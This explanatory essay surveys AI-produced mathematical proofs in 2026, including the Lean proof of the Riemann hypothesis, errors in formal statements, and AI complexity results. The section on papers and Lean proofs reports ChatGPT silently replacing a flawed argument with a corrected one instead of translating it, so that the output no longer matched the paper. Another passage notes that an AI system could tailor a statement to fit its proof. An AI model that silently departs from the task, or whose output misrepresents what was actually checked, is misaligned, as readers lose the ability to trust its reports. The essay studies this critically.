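Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks on the day of the release, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He ran them with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These are the main results, with times in UTC:

| Check | Result | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Rerun Lean's kernel on every file | All accepted | about 18:17 |
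| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads | 19:05 |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| Compare the five statements with the challenge, using con-leche | All five match | 21:19 |
| Run lean4lean on every file | All accepted | about 21:55 |

Sutherland also confirmed that the five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. Comparing the copies would have revealed any change to Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

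Five files made lean4lean stop because they exceeded its default step limit, but they passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they couldn't handle one of the definitions in the proof, though a newer version of con-leche could.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next afternoon and addressed Buzzard's four questions. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Comparator and con-leche had confirmed that the proved theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several checkers, now including con-ron, had accepted the proof. These checkers worked from the exported file, which is only data, so hostile code hidden in the 17 million lines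 could not have interfered with them.

Anyone with enough memory can download the exported proof and repeat the check. The download is 7.7 gigabytes and unpacks to about 62 gigabytes, and con-leche needs around 50 gigabytes of memory to check it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled the proof himself, listed its axioms, reran it through the kernel and checked it with nanoda. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all four steps finished without errors on 21 November.

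The theorem is hard to doubt after these checks. For it to be false, either Mathlib's statement would have to be wrong in a way that its reviewers missed, or several separately written checkers, two of them with soundness proofs, would have to accept the same false proof. Claude helped find the proof, wrote con-leche and ran some of the checks, but people don't have to take its word for the results, because they can run nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote. People had to read only a few lines of Lean and the definitions behind them.

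### A human draft on the same day

About an hour after Tao mentioned Alpöge's proof on his blog, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a different proposed proof. *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) presented a draft by Alessandro Masullo, "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford and Masullo's former doctoral adviser, had been studying the draft closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. They had hoped to give Masullo a year at Stanford to polish it, but released it early because of the AI proof.

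The draft was 940 pages long. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added an update saying that several people had told him of problems they had found in the proof with the help of AI models. These reports do not settle whether the argument works. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on his blog Persiflage, the number theorist Frank Calegari doubted the proof but didn't take the AI analyses at face value either, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

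Masullo's draft was much easier to read than Alpöge's code, and it had an author who could presumably explain every page. Yet after months of reading, experts had not established whether the draft was correct, while machine checks took about a day to establish this for the 17 million lines of code. Vakil hoped that people would formalise the draft.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The length of Alpöge's proof turned out to be a poor guide to how long it had to be, though many people had taken it as a sign that nobody would ever understand the proof. Volunteers first tried to trim the code automatically. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that deleting everything the final theorems didn't use would remove only about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument took up 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools it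 needed, many of them well-known theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite as *grh-lean*. It proves the same five statements in about 76,000 lines of code, roughly 190 times fewer than the original, which had about 14.7 million without comments and blank lines. Rubinstein ran comparator in paranoid mode on this compact edition, and after five hours all six kernels that comparator uses had accepted the proof. Jay notes that it compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary machine with 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already installed, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented one.

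Better libraries can't explain all of this. Even the 6.6% that made up the final argument was about a million lines, more than ten times the length of the whole compact edition. So the original must have been far longer than necessary, as Alpöge more or less admitted. He wrote that he found big numbers "extremely hilarious" and, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, had decided to make the proof as long as possible.

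A proof's length can be a misleading guide to how much it proves. In another Lean project from the same month, researchers confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for zeros up to a height of 100 million (the height is the imaginary part of s). According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), this took 240 million lines, including comments and blank lines, and 240,000 hours of processor time. The proof for all zeros is far shorter.

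Jay estimates that the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this uses the joke figure of 250,000 pages. With 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because dense code probably needs more explanation per line. Sernau's team also released a more readable edition, with a clearer structure and many comments. It has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact one.

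If an AI system produced a proof of P ≠ NP with millions of lines, the length would be weak evidence that people could never follow it, because the length of a first version depends mostly on how the system worked and what the library already contained.

### What people can explain so far

People worked out the overall shape of the proof almost immediately. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), describes one hard estimate followed by two steps that mathematicians understand well:

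1. Certain weighted sums over the primes stay below roughly the square root of x on long stretches of numbers. Each stretch runs from some Y to Y^(3/2), for example from 10,000 to a million, and there are such stretches arbitrarily far out.
2. Each zero of the zeta function adds a kind of wave to sums like these. If a zero had a real part above 1/2, its wave would grow too tall for the bound, so no such zero exists.
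3. Apart from the exceptions at −2, −4 and so on, the zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line where the real part is 1/2. There are none on the right, so there are none on the left, and all of them lie on the line.

Lean lets people study these parts separately. The atlas includes a separate machine check of the last two steps, with the hard estimate as an explicit assumption. A number theorist can learn how those two steps work while taking the estimate on trust.

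Almost all the difficulty is in proving that estimate. The argument uses Galois representations and other advanced tools, and Torres mentions the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. An expert in one area may have to learn several others to follow it.

Rubinstein has gone further than the atlas by writing a guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. In it he tries to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory, for the zeta function only. The first version, on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two simpler estimates derived from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of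 them outright. The Lean proof doesn't depend on the guide, so these gaps don't cast doubt on the theorem. But no program has checked the guide's prose, so readers can't assume that it describes the Lean proof correctly.

Tao had anticipated this unevenness on the day of the release. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranked that day's three big results by how well people had "digested" them. Alpöge was an author of all three. The first was a human-readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in finite time even without an outside force. The second proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. People could technically read it, and its strategy was clear, but it still needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis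 came last because it existed only in Lean. All three results had formal proofs, so the order did not reflect how certain they were.

Tao found it somewhat comforting that mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge about the proof, though it is unclear how much this helps. The New York Times, quoted by Calegari, reported that Conrad thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Calegari assumed that Alpöge didn't understand all of it, but asked whether Alpöge should have thrown it away. He argued that having a proof no longer means understanding it, and that mathematicians can still try to understand this one. Before the proof was rewritten, Aaronson expected that this would probably take years. The rewrite came less than a week after the original and included comments and a guide to the proof's structure.

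## Whether the statement that was checked is the one intended

People could trust the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it because experts had vetted the statement it proved. A kernel confirms only that a proof establishes a particular formal sentence, so a person has to judge whether that sentence expresses what mathematicians mean by the theorem. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch writes that "the issue is not bugs in Lean" but the possibility that someone codes the theorem incorrectly.

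### Statements that compile but say the wrong thing

On Xena, Buzzard gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The statement "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ" is well-formed in Lean, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement should also require a, b and c to be greater than 0.

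This mistake would probably be noticed quickly, since nobody can prove a false sentence unless the checker has a bug. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Suppose someone tried to fix the sentence but wrote c < 0 instead of c > 0. No natural number is below 0, so the theorem would cover no cases, and a one-line proof would pass. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* calls such statements "vacuous", because nothing can satisfy their assumptions, so any conclusion follows.

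A Lean file can also prove a theorem other than the paper's main one. Of the 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code doesn't prove the conjecture, but it does prove Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls "already an impressive achievement". OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that some formalisations were unfinished when the company released the papers.

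Stating a theorem formally sometimes takes thousands of lines. Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups refers to a list of groups, and Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the 26 exceptional ones. The statement therefore depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups.

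He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a slip in the definition of the Monster had produced some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The statement "Every finite simple group is on the list" would then be false, and nobody should be able to prove it. But a slip that made the list too long could go unnoticed. In the extreme case, a definition that let in every finite group would make the statement trivially true.

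An open problem has no proof to test its formal statement against. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public repository of formal statements of the Clay Institute's seven problems. In September 2026 Buzzard showed that its version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, was vacuous. The definition of the shapes in the conjecture put conflicting conditions on their points, so none of the shapes had any points and the statement could be proved without doing any geometry. Another part of the definition was so loose that repairing only the first flaw would have made the formal conjecture false. A more careful attempt, proposed for a Google DeepMind collection, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

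### P ≠ NP, written out

To state P versus NP in Lean, you have to define a machine and count its steps. An ordinary Lean function isn't enough because, as Eric Wieser pointed out on Lean's discussion forum, Lean treats two functions as equal if they always give the same values. A method that sorts a list in a second and one that takes a century are therefore the same function, so it makes no sense to ask how fast that function is.

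A formal statement of P ≠ NP says roughly this:

1. **Problems.** Fix a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1. A problem is a set of strings, namely those for which the answer is yes.
2. **Machines.** A machine has a tape, a finite number of states and a finite table of rules. At each step it reads one symbol, and the table determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters. It starts with the input on the tape and stops when it enters a "yes" or "no" state.
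3. **Polynomial time.** A machine runs in polynomial time if there is a number k such that, for every input of length n, it stops within nᵏ + k steps.
4. **P.** A problem is in P if some polynomial-time machine answers yes to exactly the strings in the set.
5. **NP.** A problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time machine V and a number k with the following property. A string w of length n is in the set exactly when V answers yes to the pair (w, y) for some string y of length at most nᵏ + k.
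6. **P ≠ NP.** Some problem is in NP but not in P.

Lean would also need a rule for writing the pair (w, y) as a single string. Small slips in a statement like this can ruin it. Here are three:

- **Letting k depend on the input.** Suppose line 3 said "for every input there is a number k such that the machine stops within nᵏ + k steps". If a machine took a trillion steps on some input, you could choose k to be a trillion. Every machine that always stops would then count as running in polynomial time. P and NP would both contain every problem that a computer can solve at all, and P = NP would be easy to prove.
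- **Leaving out the limit on the length of y.** Then y could be a complete record of a program's run, and V could check the record in time polynomial in the record's length. So the halting problem would be in NP. But no machine can solve it, so it isn't in P, and P ≠ NP would follow immediately.
- **Writing numbers as rows of strokes.** Another way to state P ≠ NP is to pick one NP-complete problem and say that it isn't in P. For example, do some of the numbers on this list add up to a given target? You can solve this by making a table of every total you can reach, up to the target. The table is usually far too big, because a target with 30 digits allows about 10³⁰ totals. But if the formal statement writes 1,000 as a thousand strokes, the input is at least as long as the table, and the method runs in polynomial time. "This problem is not in P" would then be false even if P ≠ NP.

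Until September 2026, the P versus NP statement in the Millennium repository had an error with the same effect as the missing length limit. It encoded the strings y in a way that put every problem in NP, including problems that no computer can solve. Anyone who noticed could have "proved" P ≠ NP with no `sorry` and no extra axioms, and nanoda, con-leche and comparator could all have correctly accepted the proof. The corrected version requires y to be a string over a finite alphabet.

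The repository also keeps P = NP and P ≠ NP as separate targets. The combined statement "P = NP or P ≠ NP" is true by logic alone, so proving it would not settle the question. The same mistake is harder to spot in the Navier–Stokes problem, which can be solved by proving any one of four statements. Statement A is, roughly, that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Statement C is that some flow, with some outside force, doesn't. If A is false, then some flow breaks down under a force of zero, which makes C true. So "A, B, C or D" has an easy proof that involves no fluid dynamics, and the repository includes it as a warning.

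### Why there was so little to build on

Fortnow could not get any AI to produce a full Lean proof that P is closed under complement, meaning that swapping the yes and no answers to a problem in P gives another problem in P. He told readers of the blog Computational Complexity not to waste their time using Lean to attack P versus NP, because the field is "very messy to formulate technically".

In *Synthetic Mathematics for the Mechanisation of Computability Theory and Logic*, Forster explains why such easy facts cause so much trouble. People who study computability usually describe a procedure in words and assume that some machine can carry it out, but a formal proof has to build the machine. Forster uses Andrej Bauer's term "invisible mathematics" for the work that the words leave out. This work makes these proofs "several orders of magnitude more involved" to formalise than those in other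 areas. He adds that every approach to formalising Turing machines had left the people who tried it dissatisfied.

Readers of Fortnow's post suggested defining P without these machines, for instance by starting from the problem of evaluating a circuit. This can make some proofs shorter, but then somebody has to show that the new definition gives the same class P, which one reader called the tricky part.

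The formalisation of complexity theory has advanced quickly. In *The Cook-Levin theorem* (2025), Balbach formalised Cook's theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle, with definitions of P, NP and polynomial-time translation. In November 2025 TongKe Xue asked on Lean's discussion forum whether Mathlib had the theorem too, having found only Turing machines there. By July 2026, a month after Fortnow's remark, a separate Lean library, *Complexitylib*, had Cook's theorem, along with P, NP, Boolean circuits and several closure properties. So Fortnow's failed experiment is weak evidence about what AI systems can formalise now. But a reader of Computational Complexity says AI did much of the work on *Complexitylib*, so people can't rely on it as they rely on Mathlib until experts have reviewed its definitions.

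### Running times, translations and algebraic circuits

OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis shows that a faithful formal statement can still differ from the paper's. As Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) explains, the Lean version concerns an algorithm that counts the ways to make a formula true. The formula's brackets all have limited width, as in 3-SAT, and it must be written in a standard encoding. The Lean version bounds both the algorithm's running time and the machine's tape use. The exponent in the time bound is a constant multiple of n·(log log n)²/√(log n), whereas the paper has log log n without the square.

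At a million variables, with constants of one and base-two logarithms, the paper's exponent is slightly below a million, but Lean's is about 4.2 million, which is much worse than trying every assignment. For large formulas, the Lean bound beats trying every assignment only when the number of variables reaches 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It still refutes the hypothesis, which was only about what happens as the number of variables grows without limit. But anyone who wants to rely on the paper's better exponent has to check the paper.

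The unique games conjecture says that a certain approximation problem is NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a formal statement of the conjecture has to define translation. If the definition allowed any function, almost every problem would count as NP-hard, because you could send every yes-input to one fixed yes-example and every no-input to one fixed no-example. Anyone who reads a Lean statement of the conjecture therefore has to check that it requires a machine to compute the translation in polynomial time.

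Algebraic circuits are much easier to define. A circuit is a list of gates, each of which is a variable, a constant, or the sum or product of two earlier gates, and its size is the length of the list. It computes a polynomial, and the permanent is also a polynomial, so the definition has no tape, encoding or running time that could be stated wrongly. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included new lower bounds on the size of such circuits for the permanent. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, all ten results came with Lean proofs.

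You can still choose the wrong number system for the circuits. In arithmetic modulo 2, −1 equals 1, so the permanent equals the determinant, which small circuits can compute. A statement of VP ≠ VNP that defined both classes with the permanent and allowed arithmetic modulo 2 would therefore be false.

### A "machine-verified" proof with two extra axioms

The README of *p-neq-np-lean*, a public repository, announces a "machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP". The argument concerns Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Deciding whether a network has one is NP-complete, and the main theorem states that circuits for this problem must have exponential size. The code contains no `sorry`, and the README explains how to confirm this with a text search.

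But the main theorem, whose name ends in "unconditional", depends on two extra axioms. The README describes both as "classical results with published proofs". The first is credited to a 1983 paper by Alfred Aho, Jeffrey Ullman and Mihalis Yannakakis, but the README says a few lines later that the second combines two propositions from the project's own paper. The proof needs this second axiom to get from formulas, which are circuits where each gate feeds at most one other gate, to circuits in general. So a key step of the new argument is an assumption, and Lean can confirm only that P ≠ NP follows if you grant it.

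You can find these axioms without understanding any complexity theory. Lean would list them on request, and comparator would reject the proof unless they were on its list of permitted axioms. Someone who only compiled the code and searched for `sorry` would miss them. The package's listing, *p_ne_np*, mentions "0 sorries, 2 axioms", but a reader could easily mistake this for a good result.

The README also says that the proof of an exponential lower bound for formulas needs no extra axioms. That bound would be a great breakthrough on its own. A reader of Fortnow's June post complained that nobody had proved even a superpolynomial bound of this kind for an NP problem in almost 40 years. So it would be sensible to read the definitions in that theorem closely too.

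Other projects have reached the opposite conclusion. *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) describes a fast algorithm for a problem about a geometric object called the pedigree polytope. Unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, P = NP and P ≠ NP can't both be stated faithfully and proved completely in it. The words "machine-verified" in a title are therefore very weak evidence that a paper has proved its claim.

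The page for *P vs NP*, a third Lean project, states more candidly that the main results depend on two unproved hypotheses and do not establish P ≠ NP. It also reports that one of the project's older sets of assumptions contradicted itself, so any statement could be proved from it. The project now includes a formal proof of that contradiction.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Many AI results come with a paper for people and a Lean proof for the checker. Lean checks only the Lean proof, but people can easily take its approval to cover the paper too. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had not yet digested the proof of a theorem he had long hoped to prove, but he presumed it was correct, partly because there was supposedly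 a Lean version.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that Lean's approval of a translated proof may not show whether the proof in the original paper is correct. In their simplest example, the theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial is 1 but this product is −1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, but ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this corrected proof and never checked the original one.

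They think this follows naturally from how AI systems translate proofs. The system keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process tests whether the code still follows the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the system can only get its code accepted by departing from the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code, and found two clear differences:

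- One lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to an equation. The paper needs bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the function you start from, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves less. The two proofs add up slightly different infinite series.
- Another estimate limits the effect of pressure when you compare two possible flows. Lean's version contains an extra quantity, which measures how sharply the difference between the flows varies from place to place, and it uses a different argument.

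These findings show that the Lean proof does not faithfully translate the paper, but they do not show that the paper is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the paper is correct, and they accept that the Lean code "tells us that the theorem is correct".

If you want to know whether a theorem is true, that concession removes most of the worry. When the headline statement matches the intended one and the proof passes the check, the theorem is true regardless of what is in the paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes OpenAI as saying it had established statements C and D of the official problem. To test that, you would compare the headline statement in Lean with the official wording, and the number of derivatives a lemma uses wouldn't matter.

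The difference does matter to people who want to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas. A mathematician who cites the version with m + 4 derivatives is relying on a statement that this Lean theorem doesn't prove. So if an AI system released a proof of P ≠ NP with a readable paper and a Lean certificate, the certificate could settle the question while the paper still needed ordinary refereeing. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't remove that need, because someone would have to check the translation too.

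Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can translate every possible text faithfully. This doesn't prevent people from working out whether one page of Lean expresses the statement that P ≠ NP.

### Making a statement easier to trust

The most obvious remedy is to keep the statement short by using definitions that experts have already reviewed. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, from more than 700 contributors. Lean's benchmark for AI systems favours problems whose statements mostly use Mathlib's definitions, plus "a page or so" of extra ones.

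When new definitions are unavoidable, you can keep them apart from the proofs. *Complexitylib*, whose slogan is "Statements you can audit, proofs you don't have to", puts definitions in short files for people to read and most of the proof work elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* shows statements from research papers beside their Lean versions, but warns that people still need to verify that the two match.

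It also helps to prove simple facts about the definitions and see whether they behave as expected. For P and NP, good tests would include these:

- **A computer can solve every problem in NP, given enough time.** This fails if the definition leaves out the limit on y, and it would have exposed the mistake in the Millennium repository.
- **Some problem that a computer can solve is not in P.** This fails if k can depend on the input.
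- **3-SAT is NP-complete.** This could reveal many mistakes in how the statement encodes formulas, pairs and translations.

Contributors who change a statement in the Millennium repository are now asked to add a test showing that the new version isn't trivially provable or refutable. Each test rules out some ways the statement could be wrong, but passing the tests doesn't prove that it is faithful.

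Finally, two groups can write the statement separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent, without solving the problem itself. The Millennium repository has such a proof linking its version of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib's. For P ≠ NP, one group could use the six lines above and another could state that 3-SAT is not in P. The groups should work from different sources if possible. Balbach's work and *Complexitylib* both drew on Arora and Barak's textbook, so the same misreading of it could appear in both.

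Rute would like agreed challenge files for many open problems, though he warns that these could contain mistakes too. It is best to write them before anyone has a proof, so that nobody, including an AI system, can adjust the statement to fit the proof.

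## What AI proofs in complexity theory have looked like

Agreed challenge files would help people decide whether an AI system had proved P ≠ NP, but they wouldn't make the proof easier to read. The best evidence about how readable it might be comes from the complexity theorems that AI systems proved in October and November 2026, several of which settled problems that had been open for decades. People could explain some of the proofs within days but have barely begun to explain others.

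### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. Retraction Watch put the number of manuscripts at 722, while Fortnow put it at 712 in a later post on Computational Complexity. According to Aaronson's *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026), a collection of his blog posts, the company had tried its latest internal model once on each of about 4,000 problems, for about three hours each. So the model made progress on roughly 9% of them.

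Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Aaronson notes that the retraction involved partial progress on the Hodge conjecture. Lean doesn't accept a proof that depends on a wrong sign, but fewer than half of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

The prose could be careless even when the theorem had a Lean proof. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, looked at a manuscript about how far you can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with r colours before k equally spaced numbers must share a colour. The manuscript gave the previous record as a multiple of rᵏ, when it was a multiple of rᵏ⁻¹. Gasarch wondered what else was wrong, but assumed that the proof was correct.

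The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently nobody had yet understood more than a handful of the proofs. Complexity theorists started with the ones they cared about most.

### The unique games conjecture

Subhash Khot's unique games conjecture is about systems of very simple equations. Each equation fixes the difference between two unknowns, and you keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime p. For example, take p = 7 and these three equations:

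x − y = 1, y − z = 2, x − z = 4

The first two imply that x − z = 3, so you can satisfy any two of the equations but not all three.

If all the equations in a system can hold at once, you can easily find a solution by picking any value for one unknown and working out the others from the equations, one after another. This stops working if even 1% of the equations are wrong. If the wrong ones are spread at random, a chain of 300 equations has only about a 5% chance of avoiding them all.

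According to the conjecture, even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies just 1%. The prime p has to be large, because random guessing satisfies about one equation in p. The conjecture matters because it implies that, for many optimisation problems, the best known approximation methods are already the best possible, unless P = NP. One such problem is splitting a network of people into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups.

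OpenAI's proof translates an NP-complete problem into equations like these. Like the transparent proofs of the 1990s, it encodes proposed solutions with an error-correcting code, so that a few random tests can expose a mistake. Choosing the code is the difficult part. The Hadamard code lists, for every group of bits in a message, whether the number of ones in that group is odd or even. A 10-bit message needs 1,024 entries. The long code, used in many earlier proofs of this kind, lists the value of every possible yes-or-no function of the message, which takes 2¹⁰²⁴ entries for the same message.

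The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the evening of the release she texted him that OpenAI's paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Many of its citations were irrelevant, and it didn't explain why the earlier results it relied on applied despite known impossibility results. She had to ask Astra, another OpenAI model, what the central construction was meant to do, and Astra assembled the answer from claims throughout the paper. The code was neither the long code nor a shorter version of it, and she called it "alien craziness". She still thought there might be a proof with a more natural code.

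Moshkovitz spent nearly all of the next three weeks on the proof, which she studied with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, again with help from Astra. By 30 October she had given two talks on it in Berkeley and was about to give a two-hour version in Austin. In her summary of the talk, she describes the main innovation as a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test". A noise test usually checks whether an entry of the code stays the same when you slightly alter its position. She also picked out two ingredients that people might reuse elsewhere, including a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

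An expert went from "alien craziness" to what she called a "mental map" of the proof in about three weeks. But this was close to the best possible case, because the readers included the person who posed the conjecture and some of the people best prepared to understand a proof of it, and they had a strong reason to spend weeks on it.

Fortnow took a quicker approach. He asked Claude to write a better version of the proof and put the result online. In Computational Complexity, he writes that Claude may be worse than OpenAI's unreleased model at finding proofs but is better at writing them up. Lean had checked OpenAI's formal proof, not Claude's exposition, so readers of the exposition can be confident that the theorem is true but not that every explanation is correct.

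Fortnow also thought people were judging the AI papers by too high a standard, because early versions of human proofs are often messy too. As a new graduate student in 1985, he read a handwritten manuscript by Håstad about the limits of shallow circuits, and after many hours he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the proof, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details. "I had nothing", Fortnow recalls. He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

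### L = BPL

Another of the October results, L = BPL, means that whatever a program with very little memory can do reliably by tossing coins, another program can do without them, using at most a constant multiple of the memory. The memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In a network of a billion people, for example, it takes about 30 bits to store one person's number, so the program can remember a few people but not everyone it has visited. Such a program could use coins to look for a connection between two people by wandering at random from friend to friend.

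Aaronson writes that nobody seriously doubted that L = BPL, although a group of researchers worked on proving it. OpenAI first released its proof without a Lean version, and Fortnow used it as an example in a post about why complexity theory is so hard to formalise. He described a step in another proof that was so obvious he had never thought to mention it: a machine can compare strings bit by bit and combine a few yes-or-no answers in polynomial time. Even this step was very complicated to formalise. Before he published the post on 15 October, OpenAI released a Lean proof of L = BPL, so he added a note that readers might want to ignore the post.

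### The exponential time hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI announced its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that, like OpenAI's, also counts the ways to make a formula true. Both companies had formal proofs in Lean. The website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it as mainly AI-generated text, with "some parts" understood by humans.

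People simplified this result much faster than they simplified the unique games proof. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler version. Computational Complexity explains that they aimed for simplicity rather than the best running time. Any running time that grows more slowly than every 2^(cn) refutes the hypothesis, so a proof can settle for a slower algorithm and skip some of the work.

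People also began using the result straight away. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that it gives a slightly faster way to solve every problem in NP. If a multitape Turing machine can verify a solution in T steps, the obvious way to find one takes time exponential in T. The new method reduces the exponent to roughly T·(log log T)³/√(log T), up to a constant factor. On 29 October, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999, set up a website with Ryan Williams to discuss the refutation.

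About a month after the announcement, Siggy (2026) roughly outlined the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a post on a general-interest blog. Siggy has a doctorate in physics, not computer science. A week later, John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a new 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who describe it as "elementary and self-contained". They write that the main ideas were their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into proofs.

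The new algorithms are useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment:

- The version in the main text only tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^(10¹⁰) variables, a number with about three billion digits.
- The faster version in an appendix does the same for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the bracketed parts of the formula), a number with 39,457 digits.

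Both numbers are far larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, so nobody could write down a formula large enough for either version. At these sizes the algorithm only starts to do something new, and it might not be faster until the formula is larger still. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic puts the crossover for its own algorithm at more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, which is far smaller than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ but still too many to write down. The earlier figure of a 3% saving at a million variables came from setting an unstated constant to one. OpenAI's actual algorithm saves nothing at that size.

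Szeider published this calculation the day after OpenAI's announcement. He didn't judge whether the proof was correct, but he checked the Lean statement and found that it expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. So within a day an expert could find out what the algorithm does on any formula people might use, which the paper doesn't cover.

### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published its own about four hours later. Leslie Valiant conjectured this in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart to P ≠ NP. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity, called the result the most important of the year so far in his field.

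The conjecture is mainly about the permanent. Consider this table:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

There are six ways to pick one number from each row without using a column twice. Picking 1, 5 and 9, for example, gives the product 45. The permanent is the sum of all six products, which Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, gives as 450:

45 + 48 + 72 + 84 + 96 + 105 = 450

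The determinant uses the same six products but subtracts three of them, and here it comes to 0.

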